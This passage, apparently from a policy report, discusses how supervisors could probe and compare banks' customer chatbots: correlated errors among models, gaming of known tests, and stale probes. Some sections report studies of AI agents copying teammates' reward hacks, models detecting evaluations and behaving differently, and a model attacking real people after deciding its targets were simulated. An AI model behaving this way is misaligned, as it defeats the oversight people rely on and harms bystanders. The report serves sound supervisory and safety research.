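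The comparison doesn't show which results are right. The bank that asked for €34 million of capital may have had the most realistic model, and the three chatbots may have detected something that the other seven missed. EU law addresses this problem in banking. The European Banking Authority organises regular comparisons of banks' internal models, and national supervisors must investigate a bank whose results differ significantly from those of its peers. But any corrective action they take must not push banks towards a preferred method or cause herd behaviour.

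Supervisors of chatbots could easily cause herding. If they contact only the banks whose chatbots give unusual answers, the safest policy for a bank is to make its chatbot answer like everyone else's. The chatbots would then disagree less without necessarily being right more often, and supervisors could no longer use disagreement as a warning that something was wrong.

### Joint failures

When all ten chatbots give the same wrong answer, there is no outlier or disagreement. A joint failure occurs when several systems fail on the same probe. A supervisor can find one only if it knows the right answer and has sent the probe to all of them.

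Suppose three chatbots each fail 100 of the same 1,000 probes. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail a given probe is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, so the supervisor should expect about one joint failure. Five or more would occur by chance in fewer than one in 200 such tests. If the supervisor finds 40, the failures are almost certainly related.

Joint failures matter because customers can't avoid them by switching banks. If one bank's chatbot gives a customer bad advice, a second opinion from another bank may correct it. But on these 40 probes, a customer could ask all three chatbots and get a wrong answer from each. Three separate audits would each show a 10% failure rate whether there were 40 joint failures or none.

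Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, measured how often this happens with commercial products. They illustrate the idea, which some of them had developed in earlier work, with a job applicant whom every employer's software rejects. Their data, however, came from an existing audit of text, image and speech products from companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. In each of the audit's eleven datasets, three competing systems had classified the same items.

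In one dataset, the three systems judged whether about 62,800 shopping reviews were positive or negative. Their error rates were 7.8%, 9.5% and 12.2%. If their errors had been unrelated, all three would have failed on about 0.09% of the reviews, or 57. All three failed on 3.9%, or about 2,450. The other ten datasets also had more joint failures than unrelated errors would produce.

When one company's system improved from one year to the next, only about 10% of the improvement, on average, came on items that both competitors got wrong, although those items made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected. In one case, Amazon's system corrected 78 failures it shared with both competitors and created 78 new ones. A supervisor who audited each product every year would have recorded progress, even though the customers whom every product failed were hardly better off.

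Toups and colleagues also point out that a company usually can't see its competitors' results, so it may not know that joint failures exist, and no company is responsible for fixing them. This is one of the better arguments for giving the job to a public authority.

Human experts also fail on the same cases. When the researchers compared two AI models with two dermatologists at judging whether skin lesions were malignant, the dermatologists were even more likely than the models to both be right or both be wrong. However, the two models were especially likely to both fail on images of dark skin, and the dermatologists showed no such pattern.

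A large number of joint failures doesn't prove that the systems share any technology. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 probes are hard, and each chatbot fails 70 of those and 30 of the 900 easy ones, for 100 failures in all. If their failures are otherwise independent, all three chatbots should fail together on about 34 of the hard probes (100 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Hard questions alone would explain most of the 40 joint failures.

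Toups and colleagues found that difficulty partly explained the joint failures in their data. In a set of photographs of faces, the systems failed together more often when people disagreed about the emotion shown. But they also failed together on some photographs that nearly everyone labelled the same way. Difficulty alone would explain the results only if about a quarter of the items were roughly three and a half times as hard as average.

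The supervisor's answer may also be wrong. If all ten chatbots "fail" a probe by giving the same reply, staff should check the answer key before they write to the banks.

### Shared mistakes among language models

Evidence since 2025 suggests that buying models from different companies protects banks from joint failures less than one would expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 language models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

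Models from the same company shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes with each other, even after the researchers accounted for which company made them. So if every bank upgrades to the best available model, the chatbots will probably make fewer mistakes, but customers may find it harder to avoid the remaining ones by switching banks.

A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the whole test. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. An audit of a single chatbot could not produce this kind of evidence. A supervisor who compared chatbots could use it to guess which ones run on the same base model, and then ask the banks whether the guess is right.

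Models also make similar errors outside general knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which failed a question on Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

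A correlation can be turned into a number of joint failures. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

joint failure rate = p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + ρ × √(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)) × √(p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>))

p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the two models' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The formula applies equally well to two chatbots that each fail 10% of the probes. If their errors are unrelated, both fail on 1% of probes. In the study, pairs of models from the same family had an average correlation of 0.36 by one measure, which would raise the joint failure rate to 4.2%. For pairs from different families the correlation was 0.26, which gives 3.3%. Choosing a different family helps a little,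 but the rate is still more than three times what unrelated errors would produce. The measured benefit was also small, since pairs from different families accepted 8.9% of the same false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another way of reading the models' internal values, pairs from different families did slightly worse.

Comparing chatbots in pairs doesn't show how often three or more fail together. Suppose again that three chatbots each fail 100 of 1,000 probes, and that every pair has 40 failures in common. All three chatbots fail on 40 probes if every pair shares the same 40, but on none if each pair shares an entirely different 40. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that no statistic about pairs can determine how often a whole group fails. A supervisor therefore has to keep every chatbot's result on every probe and count the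 probes that all of them fail.

Chen compared 67 AI systems from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, or about 5%. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of systems had predicted about 2%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

The question format made a large difference to how often all the models failed together. When the models answered graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form, there were almost no questions that every model got wrong. When they had to answer 79 of the same questions in their own words, every model failed the same ten. Multiple-choice questions let a model guess correctly by chance, and in a large group at least one usually does. In the Colombian study too, for 98.4% of questions, at least one of 15 models chose the right option. Customers don't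 give their bank's chatbot four options to choose from, so public multiple-choice benchmarks may make joint failures look rarer than they are in ordinary use.

AI graders are likely to miss these failures. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were unrelated. Together, the nine models were equivalent to only about two independent judges. Even when they were unanimous, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

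Shared difficulty, measured by how much the people disagreed, explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy on the main test, but this measure would miss any items that are hard for models and easy for people. In any case, if ten chatbots share a misconception about credit records, a panel of AI graders may well share it too and pass all ten. Staff should therefore write the answers themselves and check a sample of the replies the graders approved, as well as those on which the graders disagreed.

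Supervisors can find some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues give two models a statement and its opposite, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. If both models accept both statements, both have made a mistake. A supervisor could ask each chatbot whether missed payments affect a credit record and, in a separate conversation, whether they leave it unaffected. Two chatbots that answer yes both times share an error. The method misses chatbots that are consistently wrong. In the study, it caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes.

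Sometimes every system gives the same unwelcome answer because that answer is right. Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm used a language model to score applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, around 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms' choices had been unrelated. But some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job. A supervisor who counts refusals or rejections has to decide which were wrong before calling them joint failures.

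### How a fault is spread across a market

If ten chatbots fail 10% of probes on average, each may fail 10%, or one may fail 55% and the other nine 5%. The supervisor should probably write new guidance in the first case and deal with one bank in the second.

Kline, Rose and Walters based their grades of employers on a hiring experiment described in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). Across the more than 83,000 applications they sent, employers contacted applicants with Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than those with white names. This average doesn't show how unevenly companies discriminated. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of all the contacts that Black applicants lost.

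Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, but these differences roughly cancelled out, so on average employers contacted men and women at about the same rate. Anyone who looked only at the average would have found no problem. The gap between men and women varied more from company to company than the racial gap did.

A company's racial gap also tended to stay similar over time and across the country, which suggests that it reflected how the company recruited and not just one local manager's prejudice. Industry explained about half of the variation in gaps between companies. The gaps were smaller at companies with more centralised recruiting. This suggests a possible remedy to regulators, but the experiment can't show that centralising recruitment would reduce discrimination.

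An auditor who looked for discrimination by sending matched applications to one company could not have discovered that a fifth of companies caused nearly half of the harm. The auditor might also have worked for a year on a company that discriminated little.

This method would transfer fairly directly to chatbots. A supervisor could send each chatbot the message about missed payments hundreds of times, changing only the customer's name, and record how often it mentions free debt advice. The comparison would be cleaner than with employers, who would notice if they received hundreds of nearly identical applications.

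Small tests exaggerate how concentrated a fault is. Suppose ten banks' chatbots each fail 10% of the time, and the supervisor sends each one forty probes. By luck alone, the two with the worst results will account for roughly a third of all the failures, rather than a fifth. A supervisor who only counted failures would be likely to blame two banks for a problem that all ten had equally. Kline and colleagues used statistical methods to separate real differences from luck.

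The number of questions each chatbot receives matters too. If a large bank's chatbot answers a million questions about debt each year and gets 3% wrong, it gives 30,000 wrong answers. A smaller bank's chatbot that answers 50,000 and gets 30% wrong gives 15,000. The smaller bank's chatbot is far less accurate, but the supervisor could prevent more wrong answers by getting the large bank to fix its own. The supervisor needs the question counts to work this out, and outsiders usually can't get them.

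### Causes, and systems that react to each other

None of these comparisons shows the supervisor why a chatbot failed. For example, it was easy to see that the four Dutch chatbots leaned towards the same two parties, but hard to explain why. Toups and colleagues suspected that shared training data or components caused some of the joint failures they found, but couldn't test this because the companies disclosed so little about their products. In the three datasets that Kim and colleagues studied, characteristics such as a model's maker and accuracy explained about a third to three-fifths of the differences in how often pairs of models made the same mistake.

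A supervisor can narrow down the causes with more tests. If ten chatbots fail the question about credit records, staff can reword it to see whether the phrasing was the problem, then put it to the base models without any bank's instructions. If the base models answer correctly, the fault probably lies in what the banks have added. To confirm that, someone will still have to inspect the instructions, filters and records of at least one bank.

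Probes also miss problems that arise only when systems react to each other. The Bank of England addressed this in its system-wide exploratory scenario, completed in November 2024. The Bank asked roughly 50 firms, including banks, insurers, pension funds and hedge funds, what they would do during ten days of severe stress in financial markets. Then it told them how the group had responded and asked again.

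The firms' replies contradicted one another. Many firms planned to raise cash by borrowing against their government bonds, but banks were not willing to increase their lending by as much as those firms expected. So many firms wanted to sell sterling corporate bonds, and so few wanted to buy, that prices would have fallen sharply. Each firm's plan could look sensible to an auditor, who had no way to check the assumptions it made about other firms. An ordinary stress test would also miss these contradictions, because it examines each bank on its own.

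The exercise relied on what firms said they would do, and people under pressure may act differently. Researchers can observe directly how AI agents act when they interact. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six advanced models. The agents could see each other's work on an automatically scored task. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated.

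Most of the agents copied a cheat even when they were shown that it had been rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A supervisor who tested these agents one at a time could have correctly concluded that each rarely cheats alone, but would have badly underestimated how often they cheat in a group.

The experiments concern agents working together, and competing banks don't usually let their agents read each other's work. Chatbots that answer customers about missed payments hardly interact with each other, so this limit matters little for them. It matters much more for trading agents, which respond to prices that other agents have just moved. To test trading agents, a supervisor would have to put several firms' agents into the same simulated market, which requires the firms' cooperation and far more work than sending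 forty messages.

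## How firms adapt to known tests, and what limits it

Once banks know that a supervisor compares their chatbots, they have a reason to get better results with as little effort as possible, which may not mean improving the chatbots. A firm can game a test by building a product that behaves differently when it detects the test, fixing only the cases the test covers, or choosing which version of the product the tester sees.

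### Recognising the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-documented example. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected official emissions tests. The software checked the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. In a laboratory the wheels turn on rollers while nobody steers, so a test is easy to recognise. During a test the car ran its full pollution controls, but on the road it emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The agency's first notice covered about 482,000 cars, and Volkswagen soon admitted that about 11 million worldwide had the software.

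Repeating the official test would not have exposed the software. Researchers at West Virginia University put measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so it was hard to argue that no diesel could meet the limit outside a laboratory.

A bank could do something similar if it knew which accounts belonged to the supervisor. Isaac (2017) revealed in the *New York Times* that Uber did this to city officials, using a program called Greyball to identify those who were trying to catch its drivers working illegally. The program looked for signs such as a credit card tied to a government institution, then showed the users it flagged cars that did not exist. The city of Portland later found that Uber had used Greyball to refuse 29 ride requests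 from its enforcement officers.

### Fixing only the tested cases

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body that insurers fund, began crashing the front corner of cars into a barrier at 40 miles an hour. It tested only the driver's side. Car makers redesigned their vehicles in response, and most of the redesigned ones earned a good rating.

The institute then crash-tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had a good rating for the driver's side. In 2016 it reported that only one, the Hyundai Tucson, would have earned a good rating on the passenger's side too. In the Toyota RAV4, the barrier pushed the structure up to 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door opened.

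Unlike Volkswagen, these makers deceived nobody. Drivers were safer, and strengthening the driver's side first made some sense because every car on the road has a driver. But a buyer who took the rating as a measure of the whole car would have been wrong about the passenger seat. When the institute introduced a passenger-side rating in 2017, 10 of the first 13 midsize cars it tested earned a good score.

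A bank that learned the supervisor's forty test questions could write an approved answer to each one into its chatbot's instructions. The chatbot would then correctly explain how a missed credit card payment affects a credit record, but it might still get the same question wrong about a car loan.

### Choosing which version is tested

The clearest example from AI is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a question, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had ten, and the academic laboratories had none.

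Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, which took second place in April 2025. When the site tested the version that the public could download, it came 32nd, according to TechCrunch.

A company can benefit from entering several versions of a model and keeping the best score, even if the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the gap was luck. A company that entered 27 identical copies and kept the best could expect to gain about 20 points. Several members of the team work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but the experiment with identical copies is hard to dispute on those grounds.

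Luck would matter even more in a test of forty probes. Suppose a bank has ten versions of its chatbot, each of which fails 10% of the time. If it can try all ten on the probes and submit the one that scores best, that version will fail one or two of the forty on average. The supervisor would see a failure rate of about 3%, though customers would still get wrong answers 10% of the time.

This is a strong reason to test the chatbot that customers use instead of one the bank supplies. If the supervisor needs a test account to log in, it should require the bank to connect that account to the public version. It should also count the first result, even if the bank repeatedly asks for a retest.

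### What banks did when their own estimates set their capital

Bank supervisors have seen a different kind of gaming on a large scale. In 2007, German banks began using their own models to decide how much capital they needed for their loans. They moved their loan portfolios to the new system in stages, so Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, could compare loans under the new and old rules at the same bank.

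The banks' models gave lower risk estimates, and therefore lower capital requirements, for loans that later defaulted more often. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers calculated that the estimates understated actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were risky. Banks that stood to gain more from low estimates understated the risk more.

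Probes are harder to game in this way, because the supervisor reads the chatbot's replies instead of relying on the bank's estimate of their quality. Still, supervisors had approved these loan models, and the understatement became clear only when researchers compared the models' estimates with what happened to the loans.

### The dispute over the Federal Reserve's models

In the American stress tests, the Federal Reserve runs its own models, so a bank can't skew the estimates in its favor. It can still adjust its business to suit the models if it knows enough about them. How much banks should know became a public dispute in December 2024, when their trade associations sued the Federal Reserve for more openness. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve published its models in full for the first time. It also proposed to invite comments every year on the scenarios and any material change to the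 models.

The industry's main argument is legal. A bank that loses more capital in the test has to hold more capital afterwards, so the models work much like a law. Six trade associations argued in a joint letter (SIFMA, 2026) that firms therefore have a right to see and comment on the models. They wanted to comment on every change, including minor ones. The letter also lists places where the associations believe the models count the same loss twice. If they are right, disclosing the models has already exposed errors that went uncorrected while the models were secret.

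Secrecy also makes planning harder. American Action Forum's *The Evolution of Bank Stress Testing* explains that banks that can't see the models don't know what drives their projected losses. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, similarly said in a published statement that regulated firms should face clear and transparent rules (regreport.info, *Fed opens stress tests to public comment*, 2025).

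Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor and still a member of the board, opposed the whole package. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), he said he expected banks to use the models to buy more of the assets whose risks the models underestimate. He also expected them to make their balance sheets look safer before the test, and to take out temporary hedges that would reduce losses in the test but that they could not maintain in a real crisis. He warned that many banks might crowd into the same assets, creating a new risk to the financial system, and that banks would put less effort into their own risk management because only the Federal Reserve's models would affect their capital.

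Barr expected public comments to weaken the test as well, because banks would object to anything that raised their requirements and ignore anything that lowered them. The Federal Reserve also could not make the models secret again if disclosure turned out badly. Barr complained that the proposal included no estimate of how much gaming would increase, despite acknowledging that it would.

Two Democrats in Congress, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Maxine Waters, compared the plan to letting banks choose the exam questions and giving them the answer key. According to *Senators Urge Fed to Rescind Stress Testing Proposals*, they cited the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The companies' supervisor had to disclose its models and scenarios in full, and both companies passed the test before they needed a $187.5 billion bailout. But the supervisor also never updated its model,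 which weakens the example because it is hard to tell how much of the failure to blame on disclosure.

Others thought the Federal Reserve could be open about its stress test without weakening it. Gil (2025), in *Building Consensus on Stress Testing*, suggested guarding against gaming with a much wider set of scenarios, including some that start with a bank's failure and work backwards to the shocks that could cause it. Gil runs a company that sells scenario software, but the reasoning is sound, because a bank can't easily tailor its business to one scenario if it has to pass many different ones.

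The industry got most of what it wanted. The Federal Reserve's board approved the changes by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will take comments every year and average each bank's results over two years, starting in 2028. The Fed expects this to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese news report). Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the one that costs them more will count.

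Barr cast the only dissenting vote. His warning about gaming is still a forecast, since banks have had little time to adapt to the published models. There is more evidence for his warning that the process would slow the tests down. In February 2026 the board decided to keep banks' existing requirements until 2027, when it could use models that reflected public comments, so the 2026 test did not update those requirements. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, called this the stagnation he had predicted.

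The dispute applies only partly to chatbots. A published model shows a bank how the supervisor will treat every loan it might make, but a list of forty probes shows a chatbot firm only those forty questions. However, the firm can rewrite forty answers in an afternoon, while rearranging a large bank's balance sheet is slow and expensive. The industry's legal argument would also be weaker if the supervisor used the results only to decide which chatbots to investigate.

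### What secrecy costs

Revealing as little as possible about a test can be a mistake, although Barr's objections may suggest that a supervisor should do so. Leitner and Williams (2023) show why in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*. In their mathematical model, a bank decides whether to make a risky investment, and a regulator decides how much to reveal about the test. If the regulator reveals nothing, the bank may avoid worthwhile investments for fear of failing. Revealing everything creates a different problem, because the bank then makes any investment that will pass, including some that are bad for society.

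The same could happen with chatbots. Suppose a bank is deciding whether to let its chatbot answer questions about debt. It expects to gain £3 million if the chatbot passes the supervisor's test and to lose £5 million if it fails. The bank doesn't know the probes and puts its chance of failing at 50%. Its expected result is:

0.5 × £3 million − 0.5 × £5 million = −£1 million

So the bank blocks all questions about debt, even if most customers would have received good answers. If the supervisor publishes the probes, the bank can prepare for them, be sure of passing, and switch the chatbot on, even for questions it still answers badly.

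Leitner and Williams show that a regulator can prevent lost investment by making the secret test easier. In the example, an easier test that cut the chance of failing to 30% would give the bank an expected gain of £0.6 million, so it would let the chatbot answer. However, some bad chatbots would pass. Some disclosure may still be better, for instance when a bank's capital shortfall would do little harm.

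Another remedy for a supervisor of chatbots is to count needless refusals as failures, as China's rules do. A chatbot that blocked every question about debt would then fail too. The supervisor could also tell banks which subjects it will test and what a good answer must contain, but keep the wording of the probes secret.

### Models that recognise tests

Engineers at Volkswagen and Uber had to write software to detect testers, but AI models can learn to detect them without anyone intending it. Evaluation awareness is a model's tendency to recognise or suspect that someone is testing it.

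The AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

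A model that suspects a test does not necessarily change its behaviour. Anthropic looked for such changes by having an investigator review transcripts of Mythos 5.2's safety tests, with access to the model's internal values. In 43% of the transcripts, the evidence linked the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company published little about the effect. Without that information, readers can't tell whether suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

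In a small experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) measured this effect directly by giving Anthropic's Claude Fable models a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same change barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also seemed to lie and exaggerate about as often as Opus 5.5, so recognising a test may have suppressed only the most obvious kind of cheating.

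Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They found similar results in other companies' models. A supervisor therefore can't assume that evaluation awareness always makes test results look too good.

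### Whether ordinary questions avoid the problem

Most of this evidence comes from recognisable tests that put a model in an invented workplace, give it tools and tempt it to misbehave. A message about two missed credit card payments looks like what a bank's customers type every day, so it gives a model far fewer signs that it is being tested.

Some research suggests that models can often recognize tests. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time. Both models and people identified tests less reliably in ordinary chats than in tasks where a model used tools. Models have improved a great deal since then, so today's would probably do better.

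Unrealistic details seem to reveal that an input is a test. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises software developers to use realistic data in their test environments, because inconsistencies can reveal the test. According to Rosa Del Mar (2026), Geoffrey Irving of the AI Security Institute recommends situations close to real use, with small changes that give the model a chance to misbehave. A supervisor would therefore need to copy how customers write, including their spelling mistakes and missing information. The Dutch authority's fictitious voters would have been easier to recognise as tests because they presented a full set of policy positions.

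Evaluation awareness should affect probes about facts less than probes about selling. If a chatbot gives false information about credit records because the base model has the facts wrong, detecting a test won't help it give the right answer. But a chatbot that the bank has told to promote consolidation loans might promote them less if it detects a test.

No published study appears to have measured the effect on banks' chatbots. The AI Security Institute's figure of 96% can't settle the question, even for the model it tested, because a supervisor's results would be distorted only if the model treated probes differently from real questions. A model that suspected a test in every conversation might treat customers and supervisors alike.

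A supervisor could look for such a difference fairly easily by sending each probe twice in separate conversations, once as written and once with a sentence saying that it is part of a test. If the replies are equally good, recognising a test probably makes little difference. With the bank's cooperation, the supervisor could also compare replies to probes with replies to similar questions from real customers.

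### How well the defences work

Covert accounts are the best defence against a firm that would treat a supervisor differently. The Greyball case shows that hiding a tester's name is not enough, because payment cards, locations and patterns of use can also identify an official. A supervisor would need ordinary phones, home internet connections and accounts that also ask about other things. Forty questions about hardship from a new account in one afternoon would look odd to anyone who checked the records, even if each question seemed normal on its own.

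Each bank sees only the messages sent to its own chatbot, but a company that runs the base model behind several banks' chatbots might notice the same unusual sentence arriving from all of them. The supervisor could reword the test message for each bank or spread the messages over several weeks, though either change would make the comparison a little less exact.

Drawing probes at random from a large pool works well against firms that fix only the tested cases. Suppose the supervisor has 4,000 probes and draws forty for each round, sending the same forty to every bank. One bank learns 400 of the 4,000 and fixes its chatbot's answers to those. If the chatbot fails 10% of the others, it will still fail about 9% of the next draw. If the supervisor had used the same forty every time, the bank could have cut its failure rate on the test to zero by fixing just those.

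The obvious drawback is the work of writing 4,000 probes and checking the right answer to each. An AI model could quickly produce thousands of variations, but 4,000 versions of the same ten questions would give little protection.

Rewording a known test question mainly catches crude fixes, such as a filter that looks for one exact sentence. Language models usually understand a question however a customer words it, so a bank that corrects its chatbot's answer about credit records will probably pass a reworded test too. That is a good result, since customers who use other words also get the right answer. Regulators can learn more by changing the facts, such as asking about a car loan instead of a credit card, much as the crash testers moved to the passenger's side.

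If firms know when a test will happen, they can behave well just for that day. Munyan (2015), at the US Office of Financial Research, found that foreign banks withdrew about $170 billion from an American short-term lending market at the end of every quarter and then returned, mainly because European banks had to report their borrowing only on the last day of the quarter. A bank could likewise switch its chatbot to a more expensive base model for the week of an announced test. Sending a few probes every week at random times would make this too expensive to be worthwhile, and would also help the supervisor notice faults introduced by updates.

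None of these measures shows whether good test results mean good service, so the supervisor also needs evidence from ordinary use. Researchers at the International Council on Clean Transportation compared the official carbon dioxide emissions of new European cars with records from real driving. Real emissions were about 9% higher than the official figure in 2001 and 42% higher in 2015. Nobody could have seen from the test results alone that the official test was becoming a steadily worse guide to real driving.

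For chatbots, the nearest equivalents are complaints and incident reports. If one bank has the best test results but the most complaints per 100,000 conversations, the supervisor should find out why. A low complaint rate is less informative, because customers often don't realise that a chatbot misled them. A random sample of real conversations, with names removed, would be better evidence, but the supervisor would need the bank's help to get it and a way to check that the bank hadn't chosen the best ones.

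Penalties only deter gaming if firms expect to get caught. If a bank saves £2 million by gaming a test, and the supervisor catches one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed £20 million to make gaming unprofitable on average. In 1998 seven makers of heavy diesel engines agreed to pay $83.4 million in civil penalties because their engines polluted more on the highway than in the official test. Volkswagen began selling its rigged cars in the United States about ten years later. It eventually paid $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties, in addition to compensating owners and buying back cars.

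The rules also have to define what is forbidden. American law bans "defeat devices", which weaken a vehicle's pollution controls in normal driving. A supervisor could similarly ban banks from treating suspected testers differently and from submitting a version that customers don't get. But punishing a bank for correcting a wrong answer wouldn't make sense, even if the bank did so only because it knew the probe. A bank may also not know that its base model behaves differently in tests, so for evaluation awareness it would make more sense to require the model's developer to measure the effect and tell the banks.

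### When preparing for a test helps customers

Much preparation for a test is what the supervisor wants. A bank that corrects its chatbot's answer about credit records helps every customer who asks, even if the bank acted only because it expected the question on the test.

Crash tests show how large the benefit can be. Teoh and Lund (2011), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that when another vehicle hit the driver's side in a real crash, drivers of cars rated good in the institute's side-impact test were 70% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. That figure allows for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight. Car makers knew what the test involved, but a structure that protects a dummy's chest in a laboratory also protects a driver's on the road.

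Preparing an AI model for a test does not always help it much on other tasks. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. When they raised the share of this data in the training mixture from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test made from similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. The difference would have been noticeable mainly to people who ask questions like those on Chatbot Arena.

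Training to the test can even leave some customers worse off. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) showed that when an employer rewards only the parts of a job it can measure, workers put less effort into the rest. Similarly, a bank with a small chatbot team might spend months on hardship questions because the supervisor tests them, and neglect questions about fraud. Comparing the bank's results on fresh and reused probes can show whether an improvement extends beyond the questions it has seen, but only if the fresh probes include the subjects it had no reason to prepare for.

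A supervisor can reduce the problem by testing for things banks should do in every case. If a chatbot must mention free debt advice whenever a customer has missed payments, the easiest way for the bank to prepare is to put that rule in the chatbot's instructions. The bank would then pass the probes, and every customer who had missed payments would hear about the advice.

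## How quickly probes go stale

Probes lose value over time even if no bank tries to game them. A probe goes stale when it no longer measures what the supervisor wrote it to measure. The question may leak into a model's training data, the company may change the system, or the right answer may change. Supervisors have to replace leaked probes, but they can usually reuse probes after a system change. When the right answer changes, they may only need to correct the answer key.

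### Leaks

A supervisor can't test a hosted system without handing over the questions. When the supervisor sends the message about missed payments to ten banks' chatbots, each bank gets a copy on its own servers or its supplier's. If a bank uses a base model through an API, the company that runs the model receives a copy too.

Contracts and settings determine what happens to those copies. ConductAtlas, a site that monitors companies' policies, quotes a clause under which OpenAI may keep most API inputs and outputs for up to 30 days. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), eligible API customers can arrange for OpenAI to keep nothing after processing a request, and OpenAI doesn't train on enterprise customers' data unless they opt in. But the customer here is the bank, so the supervisor has no say in these choices. The bank may also use its own records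 to improve the chatbot, and a supervisor who tests covertly can't ask it to delete the probes without revealing which messages they are. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026), a study of model updates, notes that developers increasingly train deployed models on the traffic those models receive.

Leaking a probe without its answer probably does limited damage. The bank's records contain the probe and the chatbot's reply. If that reply was wrong, training on it could even reinforce the mistake. The probe becomes much less useful once someone adds the right answer.

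Models can memorise much of a public benchmark, including its answers. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test in which ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, was given one problem from the programming benchmark HumanEval and left to keep writing. It solved the problem, then wrote out the next ones in the set, in order. Under a strict matching rule, it reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, 80.1% of a set of school maths problems and 34.6% of a set of graduate-level science questions. These benchmarks have been online for years, in many copies. A model would memorise much less of forty probes in a bank's records, if it memorised any of them.

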